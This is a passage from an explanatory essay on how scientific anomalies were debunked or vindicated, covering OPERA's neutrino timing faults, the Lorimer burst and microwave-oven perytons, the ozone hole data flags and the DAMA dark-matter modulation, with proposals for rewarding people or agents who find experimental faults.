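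The first version of the paper gave this result a significance of 6.0σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a deviation that large about twice in a billion tries. But the significance depends on the 7.4 ns systematic uncertainty, which combined twelve sources and allowed only 1 ns for the fibre. Blinding stops people from tuning a result, but it could not reveal a wrong calibration. Adam and colleagues wrote that no known systematic uncertainty could explain the effect, offered no theoretical interpretation, and kept looking for errors.

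### A repeat that kept the fault

One plausible source of error was the statistical matching of long pulses to neutrino arrivals. From 22 October to 6 November 2011, CERN sent pulses only 3 ns long and 524 ns apart, so the physicists could match each neutrino to its own pulse. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual, and only 20 neutrinos passed the selection. They arrived 62.1 ns early, with a statistical error of 3.7 ns. By then a revised analysis of the main data gave 57.8 ns, so the two results agreed.

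The short-pulse test ruled out the statistical method, and anything else that depended on long pulses, as the cause of the early arrival times. But it used the same timing chain at Gran Sasso, with the same fibre feeding the same clock. A payer who had agreed to accept a successful repeat as proof would have recorded the claim as real and penalised any debunker who called it an artifact. A contract that relies on replication therefore needs to state which parts of the apparatus the repeat must replace.

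ICARUS, a different detector in the same laboratory, recorded neutrinos from the same short pulses. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Baiboussinov and colleagues, 2012) reports that they arrived 0.3 ns earlier than light would have, with errors of 4.9 ns (statistical) and 9.0 ns (systematic). ICARUS used the same timing equipment at CERN and the same GPS link as OPERA, but had its own detector and electronics underground. The disagreement between the two results was therefore strong evidence that the fault was in the part of the timing chain that only OPERA used.

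### Two errors in opposite directions

Giacomelli (2012), a member of OPERA, describes the search in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity*. One of the most important checks was to remeasure the delay in the 8.3 km fibre, which the physicists could not do until data-taking for 2011 had ended. On 6–8 December they found that the fibre was not properly connected at the OPERA end. Too little light was reaching the device that converts light pulses into electrical ones. Dim pulses trigger that device later, so the time signal was arriving about 73 ns later than the analysis assumed.

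If the signal that sets a clock arrives late, the clock runs behind and records every event too early. The neutrinos therefore seemed to arrive 73 ns before they did. This error was in the right direction but too big. Subtracting it from 57.8 ns meant the neutrinos arrived about 15 ns later than light would. For neutrinos of this energy, such a delay implies a mass more than a hundred times that of the electron, whereas the known limits are below a hundred-thousandth of the electron's mass. Giacomelli recalls a young colleague saying at the meeting, "let us hope that there is not a second error".

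There was. A few days later, a group from Strasbourg sent test signals into the data-acquisition system and found that the recorded time depended on when in the system's cycle a signal arrived. The system counts time with an oscillator in the master clock and restarts the count every 0.6 seconds. The oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, so by the end of each cycle the count was ahead by

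0.6 s × 0.124 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 74 ns.

A fast clock records events as later than they were, so this error had offset part of the fibre error. The clock error's average size depended on when in the cycle the neutrinos arrived. The published results imply about 22 ns for the main data (57.8 − 73.2 + 21.9 = 6.5) and about 9 ns for the short pulses, if nothing else in the analysis changed. Physicists from Bologna and Lyon recalibrated the oscillator against caesium and rubidium frequency standards.

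The 15 ns overshoot was weak evidence of another fault. The total uncertainty was around 12 ns, so the fibre correction had already made the result compatible with the speed of light. Anyone who only wanted to remove the anomaly could have stopped there and left the other fault in the apparatus.

### Dating the fault with cosmic rays

To find out when the fibre fault began, the physicists needed an independent clock that had been running for years. LVD, a detector built to catch neutrinos from collapsing stars, stands about 160 m from OPERA. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) compared the two detectors' clocks using muons, penetrating particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. The rock is unusually thin in one horizontal direction, and nearly 100 muons a year come through it and cross OPERA and then LVD. They all take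 about the same time to travel between the detectors, so the average difference between the two recorded times should stay constant.

Agafonova and colleagues found 306 cosmic-ray muons that had crossed both OPERA and the nearby LVD detector between mid-2007 and March 2012. From August 2008 to December 2011, OPERA's recorded times were early by 73 ± 9 ns compared with the periods before and after. This measurement did not require the neutrino beam or the distance to CERN.

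The dates also explain how careful physicists missed the fault. They had measured the fibre delay in 2006 and 2007, using two different methods that agreed. Those measurements were probably correct at the time, but the connection changed in August 2008, before any of the neutrino data were collected in 2009 to 2011.

The muon data confirm only the fibre fault. If the oscillator ran fast throughout, it shifted the average muon time by the same amount in every period, so comparing the periods would not reveal it.

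The two detectors had already recorded most of these muons when OPERA announced its result, including a few dozen from before August 2008. Someone with both sets of records could in principle have seen the 73 ns jump before anyone touched the fibre. The comparison had started as a study of large cosmic-ray showers.

### The corrected result and the new data

With both corrections, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 ns early, with a statistical error of 7.4 ns and a systematic error of about 8 ns, which is consistent with travel at the speed of light. The short-pulse data from 2011, which had seemed to confirm the anomaly, had the neutrinos arriving 1.9 ns late once corrected.

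A weakness of these corrected figures is that the physicists knew what answer to expect and stopped searching when they reached it. They had measured the corrections with test signals and frequency standards, so they could not simply choose values that gave the expected speed. But they could have stopped before finding other errors that happened to cancel each other out. Only new data from repaired equipment could address that possibility.

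CERN provided a dedicated run from 10 to 24 May 2012, in which ICARUS also took part. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012), a later paper with nearly the same title, describes OPERA's changes. The collaboration installed a faster light converter, monitored the fibre delay and the oscillator frequency, and added another timing system almost independent of the old one.

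| Measurement | Neutrinos early by (ns) | Statistical error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA, main data, September 2011 | 60.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| OPERA, main data, late 2011 revision | 57.8 | 7.8 | +8.3, −5.9 |
| OPERA, main data, corrected | 6.5 | 7.4 | +8.3, −8.0 |
| ICARUS, short pulses, 2011 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| OPERA, May 2012 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| ICARUS, May 2012 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 2.39 |

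### A refutation that located nothing

More than two months before anyone remeasured the fibre, Cohen and Glashow (2011), two theorists at Boston University, had concluded that the claim was wrong. In *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, they worked out what else would have to happen if neutrinos travelled that fast. An electrically charged particle that moves through water faster than light does in water gives off Cherenkov radiation. Similarly, a neutrino moving faster than light in a vacuum could lose energy by creating electron-positron pairs.

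The process can occur above a threshold energy of

E₀ = 2mₑ/√(v_ν² − v_e²),

where mₑ is the electron's mass, and v_ν and v_e are the top speeds of neutrinos and electrons as fractions of the speed of light. For OPERA's claimed speed the threshold is about 140 MeV, and the beam's average energy was more than a hundred times higher. Each pair takes away roughly three quarters of the neutrino's energy, and the rate of energy loss grows with the sixth power of the energy. Over 730 km, the average loss leads to

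1/E⁵ = 1/E_start⁵ + 1/(12.5 GeV)⁵.

A neutrino that started with either 40 or 100 GeV would arrive with about 12.5 GeV. But OPERA had detected many neutrinos with more energy than that. When Adam and colleagues divided a sample of the detected neutrinos at 20 GeV, the upper half averaged over 40 GeV.

Other work supported the argument. *Constraints on Neutrino Velocities Revisited* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2011) recalculated the energy loss in two ways and confirmed Cohen and Glashow's formulas for neutrinos of relatively low energy. The ICARUS collaboration searched its detector for the predicted pairs and found none. According to Antonello and colleagues, this limited any excess over the speed of light to 2.5 parts in 100 million, a thousandth of what OPERA had claimed.

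The formula also shows that Cohen and Glashow's argument fails if electrons have the same top speed as neutrinos, because the denominator is then zero, the threshold becomes infinite and no pairs appear. They considered this and cited evidence that the electron's top speed equals that of light to within one part in 10¹⁵. But *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) points out that such evidence comes from regions of extremely low density, so a theory in which the excess speed depends on the local density of matter could be consistent with it. According to *Superluminal Neutrinos from Gauge Field* (2011), three groups had proposed ways around the argument by October 2011.

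None of these escapes was attractive, since each needed new physics to defend a result that was the only reason to believe in new physics. Cohen and Glashow's argument justified a verdict very close to 1, and a payer deciding whether to fund research on faster-than-light travel needed little more. It didn't help a payer who wanted the detector repaired, or who wondered which other OPERA measurements relied on the same clock, because it would have been equally sound if the error had been in the survey, the GPS link or the software.

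### A standard for a successful debunk

The OPERA case suggests four conditions for accepting a particular fault as the explanation of an anomaly. The fault must be large enough to produce the anomaly, must shift the result in the right direction, and must have been present when the physicists took the data. Repairing the fault must also make the anomaly disappear. If several faults act together, their combined effect must match the anomaly.

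Each of these tests rules out at least one plausible explanation. The graphite target heated by nearly 300 °C during each long pulse, but its density fell by only 0.3% and the effect on timing was negligible. An error in the distance would have had to be about 18 m to explain the anomaly, some ninety times the surveyors' uncertainty. A debunker who found the fast oscillator first could have announced that a clock drifting by up to 74 ns explained the 60 ns anomaly. The fault was real and its size looked right, but it made neutrinos seem late. If the fibre had come loose only in 2011, it could not have explained the early arrivals in 2009 and 2010.

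Repair is the hardest condition to fake if it involves new data. A debunker can often find a recalculation that makes an old result agree with theory, but it has much less control over what a repaired detector will record. An appeal to an unidentified error fails before it reaches this condition, because it has no size, direction or date that anyone could check.

### What the reward would have to cover

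To encourage this kind of work, a payer could offer a bounty for finding the fault, on top of any payment for an accurate verdict. The debunker would state the fault's size, direction and dates in advance, then collect the bounty in stages as independent measurements confirmed them. The last part would be due after the repair.

The bounty should reward every confirmed fault that changes the result by a meaningful amount, in either direction, rather than depend on how much of the anomaly the fault removes. If the Strasbourg group had found the fast oscillator before anyone checked the fibre, correcting it alone would have raised the anomaly from 57.8 ns to about 80 ns. A debunker paid for shrinking anomalies would lose money by reporting that fault, and so would have an incentive to keep quiet about it.

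Checks that find nothing also need funding. The short-pulse run took two weeks of beam time and exposed no fault, but it ruled out a class of explanations. A debunker paid only for successful searches will avoid expensive checks or name a cause too early, while one paid the same for every check will run many trivial ones. A payer could approve checks beforehand and pay for each according to how many of the remaining candidate faults it could expose, but judging this takes expertise that the payer may have to buy elsewhere.

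Getting access is probably the hardest part of debunking an anomaly. Cohen and Glashow needed only the published claim and established physics to challenge the result. But nobody could have discovered the loose connection from OPERA's paper, which listed the fibre as one of the best-understood parts of the experiment. Finding it required permission to interrupt the apparatus, and even OPERA's members had to wait until the end of the year's run. An AI agent that analyses data would similarly need the raw files, the code and the logs, the right to rerun the analysis with one component replaced, and records from neighbouring instruments such as LVD.

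At OPERA, the people who made the claim also controlled the equipment and wanted to find the error. Giacomelli describes the result as embarrassing for all physicists. A seeker paid for anomalies would want the error to stay hidden and could delay or restrict the debunker's access. The payer can counter this by withholding the seeker's reward until the debunker has had the access it asked for, within an agreed budget.

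## Why fast radio bursts were doubted and turned out to be real

OPERA's loose fibre was a real fault and caused the anomaly. The artifact that radio astronomers found was also real, but it was more misleading. It closely resembled a claimed fast radio burst, and after 2010 many of them stopped believing in the burst. In 2015, a team traced the artifact to microwave ovens and showed that the ovens could not have produced the original signal.

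### A single burst

In 2001 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia was surveying the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own, when it recorded a burst of radio waves lasting a few thousandths of a second. The burst sat in the archive until 2007, when David Narkevic, an undergraduate at West Virginia University, found it while searching for single pulses. In *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin* (2007), Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues argued that it came from far outside the Milky Way. Astronomers called it the Lorimer burst.

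The argument rested mainly on the way the burst swept through the radio band. Free electrons in space slow radio waves slightly, and they slow low frequencies more than high ones. A pulse that leaves its source all at once therefore arrives as a sweep from high frequencies to low. The delay in milliseconds between two frequencies, measured in gigahertz, is

Δt ≈ 4.15 × DM × (1/ν_low² − 1/ν_high²).

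The burst's dispersion measure (DM), the total number of free electrons along its path, was 375 parsecs per cubic centimetre, which gives a delay of 355 ms across the band Parkes was recording (1.2285 to 1.5165 GHz). A model of the Milky Way predicted only 25 in that direction, so most of the electrons had to lie beyond our galaxy. Lorimer and colleagues put the source at up to about three billion light-years away. Bailes (2022) writes in *The discovery and scientific potential of fast radio bursts* that at such a distance the source had to be about a trillion times more luminous than any known pulsar (a spinning neutron star that emits regular pulses).

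Other features suggested that the burst came from the sky. The pulse was broader at lower frequencies, as pulses are after passing through turbulent gas in space. The Parkes receiver has 13 beams, each covering a separate spot on the sky. The burst was strong in three neighbouring beams and weak in a fourth, as expected from a single point in the sky, whereas interference from the ground usually enters all 13.

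The claim had two weaknesses. Astronomers observed the same spot for 90 hours and found no second burst. The burst was also more than 100 times brighter than the faintest signal the survey could detect, although sources scattered evenly through space should produce many faint bursts for every bright one. Lorimer and colleagues acknowledged the puzzle and predicted that other Parkes surveys already contained several similar bursts.

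An automatic filter meant to remove interference had nearly removed the burst before anyone saw it. The signal was so strong in the beam nearest the source that the filter replaced it with synthetic data. Bailes writes that nobody would have found the burst if the neighbouring beams had not also picked it up. The archive still held the original recording, so the astronomers could switch off the filter and recover the signal.

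### Signals that looked the same

The predicted bursts did not turn up. *Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins* (Burke-Spolaor, Bailes and colleagues, 2010) reported 16 signals with a similar sweep in 1,078 hours of Parkes data from 1998 to 2003. Every signal arrived in daylight and appeared in all 13 beams at roughly equal strength, which a distant point source cannot do. The team named them perytons, after a mythical winged stag that casts a man's shadow.

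Perytons undermined one of the main arguments from 2007. Lorimer and colleagues had considered it very unlikely that a transmitter on Earth could imitate the sweep so accurately, but perytons came from something on Earth and imitated it fairly well. The closest match was in the total delay, which clustered around 360 ms for perytons.

| Feature | Perytons | Lorimer burst |
|---|---|---|
| Delay across the band | Clustered near 360 ms | 355 ms |
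| Shape of the sweep | Close to the formula, but with kinks in some | Followed the formula closely |
| Beams | All 13, at similar strength | Three neighbouring beams, weak in a fourth |
| Local time | Daylight, mostly mid-morning | 5:50 a.m. |
| Pulse width | 30–50 ms | About half as wide |
| Broader at low frequencies | Not seen, but hard to measure | Yes |

Matthew Bailes and Fronefield Crawford, two of the discoverers of the Lorimer burst, helped write the peryton paper. It said that the new signals cast serious doubt on the burst, but that it was "inconclusive" whether the burst had the same origin. The paper also noted that the burst's strength in each beam matched a source directly in front of the telescope. None of the perytons had come from where Parkes was pointing.

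Burke-Spolaor and colleagues correctly concluded that perytons came from Earth, but they did not know what caused them. They considered lightning and other atmospheric processes, and calculated from the signals' fine structure that the source was more than 4 km away, which turned out to be wrong. Until someone identified the source, nobody could check whether it had been active at 5:50 on the morning of the burst.

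Duncan Lorimer and Maura McLaughlin write in Scientific American's *Flashes in the Night* that most astronomers began to suspect the Lorimer burst was a peryton. At a conference in 2011, someone asked for a show of hands on whether it was real, and Lorimer, in the front row, did not dare turn round to see the result. McLaughlin, a co-author of the discovery, came to doubt it herself. In *A search for dispersed radio bursts in archival Parkes Multibeam Pulsar Survey data*, Bagchi, Cortes Nieves and McLaughlin (2012) found four more peryton-like signals and no new Lorimer bursts, and concluded that the original was unlikely to belong to a cosmological population.

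### The microwave ovens

In December 2014 Parkes installed a monitor that records interference over a wide range of frequencies. In one week the following month, the telescope detected three perytons, each coinciding with a strong signal between 2.3 and 2.5 GHz, the range that microwave ovens use. *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) describes the staff's attempts to make a peryton on purpose.

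They put a mug of water in each of the site's ovens and ran them at high and low power. The first session produced one peryton, possibly from an oven in use in another building. The second session produced none. In the third, on 17 March 2015, they stopped the ovens by opening the door instead of waiting for the timer. The staff kitchen's oven then produced three bright perytons, each at the moment the door opened, with dispersion measures of 400 to 410. An oven in the visitors' centre produced six more, at 190 to 259. Opening the door produced a peryton about half the time.

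The two ovens explained why the 46 perytons known by then fell into two groups by dispersion measure, and why they peaked around lunchtime. Almost all those with dispersion measures above 300 had arrived when the telescope's receiver had a direct line of sight to the staff kitchen. Some details remained unclear, including how an oven produces a frequency sweep. But Petroff and colleagues could produce perytons at will, which is stronger evidence than a plausible mechanism would have been.

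They then asked whether an oven could have made the Lorimer burst. Its dispersion measure of 375 was consistent with the kitchen oven. But the telescope had been pointing almost due south, so its dish blocked the line of sight from the kitchen to the receiver. The visitors' centre had a clear line of sight, but its oven gave the wrong dispersion measure, and at 5:50 a.m. the building was closed and empty. A signal from either oven should also have appeared in all 13 beams. The team concluded that there was strong evidence the burst was astronomical.

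### Later bursts and a host galaxy

By 2015 astronomers had reported other bursts like the Lorimer burst. A second candidate, announced in 2012, was ambiguous because its dispersion measure was only 1.3 times the maximum the Milky Way could account for. In 2013 a new Parkes survey added four more. Each appeared in a single beam, and the Milky Way could account for only 3 to 6% of its dispersion. Their discoverers introduced the name "fast radio bursts".

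Even these did not convince everyone, since all had come from the telescope that also recorded perytons. Kulkarni, Ofek and colleagues (2014), in *Giant Sparks at Cosmological Distances?*, explored a model in which the bursts and the perytons both came from the atmosphere, at different heights. They called the model ad hoc but still argued that the Lorimer burst might be a peryton. Spitler, Cordes and colleagues (2014), in *Fast Radio Burst Discovered in the Arecibo Pulsar ALFA Survey*, reported a burst detected by the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which an oven at Parkes could not have caused. Its dispersion was three times what the Milky Way could supply.

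In 2016, astronomers reported ten more bursts from that source, FRB 121102. The repetition gave them a reason to keep watching the same spot with the Very Large Array, a group of linked antennas in New Mexico that can locate a burst far more precisely than a single dish. They traced the source to a dwarf galaxy about three billion light-years away, which in Bailes's judgement removed all remaining doubt that the bursts came from cosmological distances. By February 2017, astronomers agreed that fast radio bursts come from outside our galaxy, according to *Fast Radio Bursts Are Astronomy's Next Big Thing* (Gibney, 2017). *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* (Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes, 2024) reports that by March 2024 they knew of several thousand bursts and had matched almost 50 sources to host galaxies.

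The Lorimer burst has never repeated, and nobody has identified the galaxy it came from. Astronomers accept it as real because it shares the features of a confirmed class of bursts and lacks those of the artifact. A contract that pays on resolution would have to specify whether this kind of evidence is enough. If it required a repeat from the same source, the claim would still be unresolved.

### Resemblance as evidence

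Many astronomers thought the Lorimer burst could be dismissed because it resembled perytons. Perytons did show that the sweep was weaker evidence than it had seemed, but an artifact that can imitate a class of signals doesn't necessarily explain a particular one. Judging whether it does requires estimating how probable each feature of the signal would be if the signal were a peryton and if it were real. The ratio of the first probability to the second, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds that the signal is a peryton.

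The following example starts from even odds that the burst was a peryton. Burke-Spolaor and colleagues counted their 16 perytons as five independent events, because 12 had arrived within about half an hour. None of the five appeared in just a few beams, and none came at night. With so small a sample, a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next peryton has either one of these features is 1 in 7 for each feature (one more than the number of events that had it, divided by two more than the total number of events). The other probabilities are illustrative guesses.

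| Evidence | Probability if a peryton | Probability if real | Odds of a peryton afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| Dispersion measure close to 375 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 5 to 1 |
| Only a few neighbouring beams | 1/7 | 1 | 0.71 to 1 |
| Arrived before sunrise | 1/7 | 1/2 | 0.20 to 1 |
| No similar burst found by 2011 | 1 | 1/5 | 1.02 to 1 |
| Dish blocked the view of the kitchen (known in 2015) | 1/50 | 1/2 | 0.04 to 1 |

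Someone who stops after considering the matching dispersion measure will put the probability of a peryton at 83%. The beams and the time of day, both on record in 2010, lower it to 17%. The failure to find other bursts raises it to about 50%, so "inconclusive" was a fair verdict at the time. The oven tests lower it to 4%, even without counting the bursts discovered since 2012.

The search failures deserved less weight than many astronomers gave them. The original search covered dispersion measures only up to 500, and the four bursts announced in 2013 were all above that, between 521 and 1,072. A later search of the same Magellanic Cloud data found another burst at 1,187. In slides for a talk, Bailes notes that an archival search he did with Burke-Spolaor stopped at 600 and missed a real burst above that limit. If the chance of finding nothing, assuming the original burst was real, was one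 in two rather than one in five, the probability as of 2011 that it was a peryton falls from about 50% to 29%.

The calculation treats the features as independent, but an unusual peryton might differ from the others in several ways at once. It also leaves out every terrestrial source other than perytons. Still, it separates the evidence that perytons exist from the evidence that this burst was one.

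### What the debunkers had earned

A payer should have rewarded Burke-Spolaor and colleagues in 2011 for discovering perytons, even though they had not yet found the cause. They had shown that the Parkes telescope recorded terrestrial signals with a frequency sweep like that of a real burst, which everyone who later searched for bursts there needed to know. As with OPERA's faults, the size of the payment should not depend on how much the artifact explains, because that would give the debunker a reason to exaggerate.

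In 2011, the payer should not yet have paid for an explanation of the burst. By the standard the OPERA case suggests, the peryton explanation was incomplete. A peryton was about the right size and swept in the right direction, but nobody had shown that its source was active when Parkes recorded the burst. The debunker should have given a verdict of around 0.5, to be paid for when later evidence settled the claim. If a more confident debunker had declared the burst a peryton, a payer who accepted dismissals until they were overturned would have paid for a false one.

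Petroff and colleagues would have earned the full bounty for perytons in 2015, because they identified the source, reproduced the signal and accounted for the pattern of earlier detections. They would also have earned a separate payment for showing that the ovens did not explain the Lorimer burst. A debunker paid only for dismissals has no reason to check where the telescope was pointing 14 years earlier, and has some reason to avoid checking, since the answer could undermine a dismissal.

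A payer could require a debunker who reports an artifact to give a separate verdict on whether it explains each disputed claim. The payer would limit the list to claims that people already doubt, so that the debunker cannot collect fees for clearing hundreds of others. Petroff and colleagues also proposed a test for future cases, since a burst that arrives without any emission at 2.3 to 2.5 GHz is unlikely to come from a microwave oven. A payer should reward a test like that generously because it makes later verdicts cheaper and more accurate.

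### What the doubt cost

The sources describe harm to research from the doubt about fast radio bursts but do not measure it. In Popular Science's *How astronomers traced a puzzling signal to a lunchtime mistake*, Lorimer recalls that "many people just moved on" after the discovery of perytons. In Sky at Night Magazine's *The mystery of fast radio bursts*, he says the confusion made his research harder to fund. Scientific American reports that fewer papers appeared about the burst's nature.

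Doubt probably did not delay the decisive discoveries much. The Parkes survey that found the four bursts of 2013 had begun in 2008, two years before the peryton paper, and the Arecibo burst came from a survey that began in 2004. Both surveys were designed to find pulsars, so they would have continued even if nobody had believed in the Lorimer burst. Doubt might have caused a much longer delay in a field that needed a dedicated instrument to find its second example.

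Some of the scepticism was also useful. Petroff told Popular Science that whenever she presented new results on fast radio bursts, her research group asked whether she had figured out the perytons yet. Her answer gave astronomers a way to tell the two apart. Scepticism did harm when people treated the question as settled before anyone had that answer.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

The Antarctic ozone hole is a better-known example of a real effect that looked like an error. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay had been falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, to about 200. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978, but NASA had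 not announced anything.

According to the scientists who processed the data, NASA's software flagged ozone readings below 180 units as possible errors but kept them. In 1984 the team noticed that many flagged readings came from Antarctica in October 1983, and began to investigate. This differs from the popular version, in which the software automatically deleted the low readings because its programmers had assumed they were impossible, and NASA discovered the ozone hole only when it went back to its data after the British paper.

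They compared the satellite's readings with those from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units. The mismatch suggested a fault in the satellite, but the ground readings later proved wrong. The team continued despite the mismatch and submitted a summary of the low values to a scientific conference before the British paper appeared. In 1986, NASA scientists published satellite measurements that confirmed the decline and showed that it extended across the continent.

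The quality check therefore contributed to a delay, but it did not destroy the evidence. The satellite team also looked for an independent measurement, as a good debunker should, but the one they found was faulty and made a real effect look like an artifact. A verdict that relies on a second instrument should allow for the chance that the second instrument is the one at fault.

Parkes and NASA could both correct their filters' mistakes because they had kept the original data. Anyone paying for an automatic debunker should require it to keep the original data too, and should count the readings it flags. A single low ozone reading is most likely an error, but hundreds from one region in one month need an explanation. The explanation may still be mundane, since perytons also clustered around lunchtime and came from microwave ovens.

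## The DAMA dark-matter signal and the appeal to an unknown error

OPERA's physicists traced their anomaly to a loose fibre within months, and staff at Parkes traced perytons to microwave ovens within years. DAMA, an experiment in the same underground laboratory as OPERA, first reported its anomaly in 1997. Most of the evidence now goes against DAMA's dark-matter interpretation, but nobody has found what causes the signal. A debunker could justify high confidence that the claim is wrong, but could attribute the signal only to an unidentified error. Whoever pays the debunker has to decide how much that answer is worth.

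### A count that rises every June

Dark matter makes up about 27% of the matter and energy in the universe, and astronomers have detected it only through its gravity. If it consists of particles spread through our galaxy, the Sun and Earth move through them at high speed. The Earth's orbital motion adds to the Sun's motion in early June and subtracts from it in early December, so a detector should record slightly more collisions with these particles in June than in December.

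DAMA looked for this difference with sodium iodide crystals, which flash faintly when a particle deposits energy in them. The first detector, DAMA/NaI, held about 100 kg of crystals and ran from 1995 to 2002. Its successor, DAMA/LIBRA, held about 250 kg in 25 crystals and ran from 2003 to 2024.

Bernabei, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Dark Matter*, combined 22 yearly cycles from the two detectors. For flashes of 2 to 6 keV, the daily rate rises and falls by 10.1 ± 0.7 counts per tonne of crystal per keV, with a period of 0.998 ± 0.001 years. In DAMA/LIBRA this is about ten extra events a day in early June, on top of roughly 700 to 1,200. The significance is 13.7σ, so chance alone would produce such a pattern about once in 10⁴² tries.

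The pattern has other features that dark matter should produce. It appears only at low energies and is spread evenly across the 25 crystals. It is also limited to events where a single crystal flashes, as expected, because a dark-matter particle would almost never hit two. The timing fits less well, since the fitted peak falls on day 142 of the year, with an error of four days, and the expected peak is ten days later. Bernabei and colleagues count this as agreement, although the gap is 2.4 times the error.

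### Two repeats with the same material

Xenon detectors are more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA and have found no dark matter, according to *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026). But that comparison depends on assumptions about how dark matter interacts. A particle that collided with sodium or iodine but hardly ever with xenon could explain both DAMA's signal and the lack of one in xenon. Theorists have proposed such particles, though other experiments have ruled out most of the possibilities.

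Two experiments avoided these assumptions by also using sodium iodide. COSINE-100 ran in South Korea from 2016 to 2023, and ANAIS-112 ran in Spain from 2017 to January 2026. A dark-matter signal should have the same size and timing at both sites as at Gran Sasso. The crystals in both experiments contained more radioactive contamination than DAMA's, so each experiment needed years of data to test a signal of that size.

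*Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of the two experiments. The table gives the size of the yearly modulation in counts per day per tonne per keV.

| Experiment | 1–6 keV | 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|
| DAMA | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| COSINE-100, full data | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 3.1 |
| ANAIS-112, six years | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
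| COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 combined | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

The combined data show no significant modulation and exclude DAMA's at 4.7σ in the wider energy range and 3.5σ in the narrower one. The exclusion in the narrower range depends heavily on ANAIS-112, because COSINE-100's value there is about as far from zero as from DAMA's. Martinez and colleagues attribute COSINE-100's weaker result to a small upward fluctuation early in its data.

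A null result is evidence against an effect only if the experiment could have detected it. Carlin and colleagues tested this for the first three years of data by simulating about 10,000 experiments with DAMA's signal added, and their analysis recovered the signal's size with an average error of about 4%. Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*, found that ANAIS-112's efficiency would have to fluctuate by around 5% to hide the signal, while the measured fluctuations are about 0.3%.

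In *Search for Annual Modulation in Combined ANAIS 112 and COSINE 100 Data*, Godse and Desai (2025) independently reanalysed the first three years of data. With the period held close to a year, the data favoured a wave over a constant rate by a factor of 2.3 at most, which is negligible. Because they allowed a wave of any size, their test shows that the data contain no clear modulation, but it does not show that the data exclude a modulation of the size DAMA reports.

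The main remaining caveat is that DAMA's crystals may respond differently from those in ANAIS-112. An atomic nucleus struck by a particle produces less light than an electron that receives the same energy, and the ratio of the two amounts of light is called the quenching factor. DAMA's physicists measured 0.30 for sodium, while the ANAIS team measured about 0.21 for crystals like its own. If the crystals really differ that much, DAMA's range of 2 to 6 keV corresponds to about 1.3 to 4 keV in ANAIS-112. Amaré and colleagues searched that range too and found no modulation, which conflicts with DAMA at 4.2σ. But they could not fully check DAMA's signal between 1 and 2 keV, because some of the corresponding flashes would fall below their threshold. COSINE-100 provides only a limited check on this caveat, because the same manufacturer grew its crystals and those of ANAIS-112 from similar powders.

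*Hunting dark matter* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the results are very difficult to reconcile with a dark-matter interpretation of DAMA's signal without significant tuning. Martinez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. All three work on experiments designed to test DAMA, but they list the source of its modulation as still unknown.

### An explanation with the wrong sign

Physicists have proposed many ordinary causes of the signal, including radon, temperature, electronic noise, helium leaking into the light sensors, neutrons, and cosmic-ray muons, whose number underground varies with the seasons. According to Martinez and colleagues, none of these is likely to produce a modulation of the right size and timing year after year.

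Another possible error is in the analysis. DAMA's physicists divide their data into cycles of about a year, most of which start around September, and subtract the average rate of each cycle. If the background is constant, this doesn't distort the data. If the background rises steadily, the rate is below the cycle's average in the autumn and winter and above it in the spring and summer. Fitting a yearly wave to the data then gives a peak near June, even though the rate isn't oscillating.

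For a cycle that starts in early September, a background that rises by Δ over the year produces a false modulation of about Δ/π. To produce DAMA's 10 counts, the background would have to rise by about 32 counts each year, or 3 to 5% of the total rate. A falling background produces the opposite wave, which peaks near December.

*An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method* (Adhikari, Carlin and colleagues, 2022) tests DAMA's procedure on three years of COSINE-100 data. Modelling the background as a smooth decay gave no significant modulation (4.8 ± 5.5). Subtracting yearly averages, as DAMA does, gave a highly significant modulation (−44 ± 6) that came from the analysis alone. The sign was negative because COSINE-100's radioactive background was decaying.

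Adhikari and colleagues then simulated DAMA/LIBRA 1,000 times with no dark matter and with the same mix of contaminants as a COSINE-100 crystal. One run gave −9.8 ± 0.8, and the others were similar. This is almost exactly the size of DAMA's signal but has the opposite sign. They did not claim to have explained DAMA. Like OPERA's fast oscillator, the fault they studied has about the right size but shifts the result the wrong way.

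Bernabei and colleagues replied that a decaying background can only make them underestimate a real signal, which is correct for cycles that start in autumn. They also argued that a drifting background should appear in events where several crystals flash, and that DAMA's data show no modulation there. This second argument is weaker than it looks because Adhikari and colleagues found no strong modulation in COSINE-100's multiple-crystal events either, even though the subtraction had created a large one in the single-crystal events.

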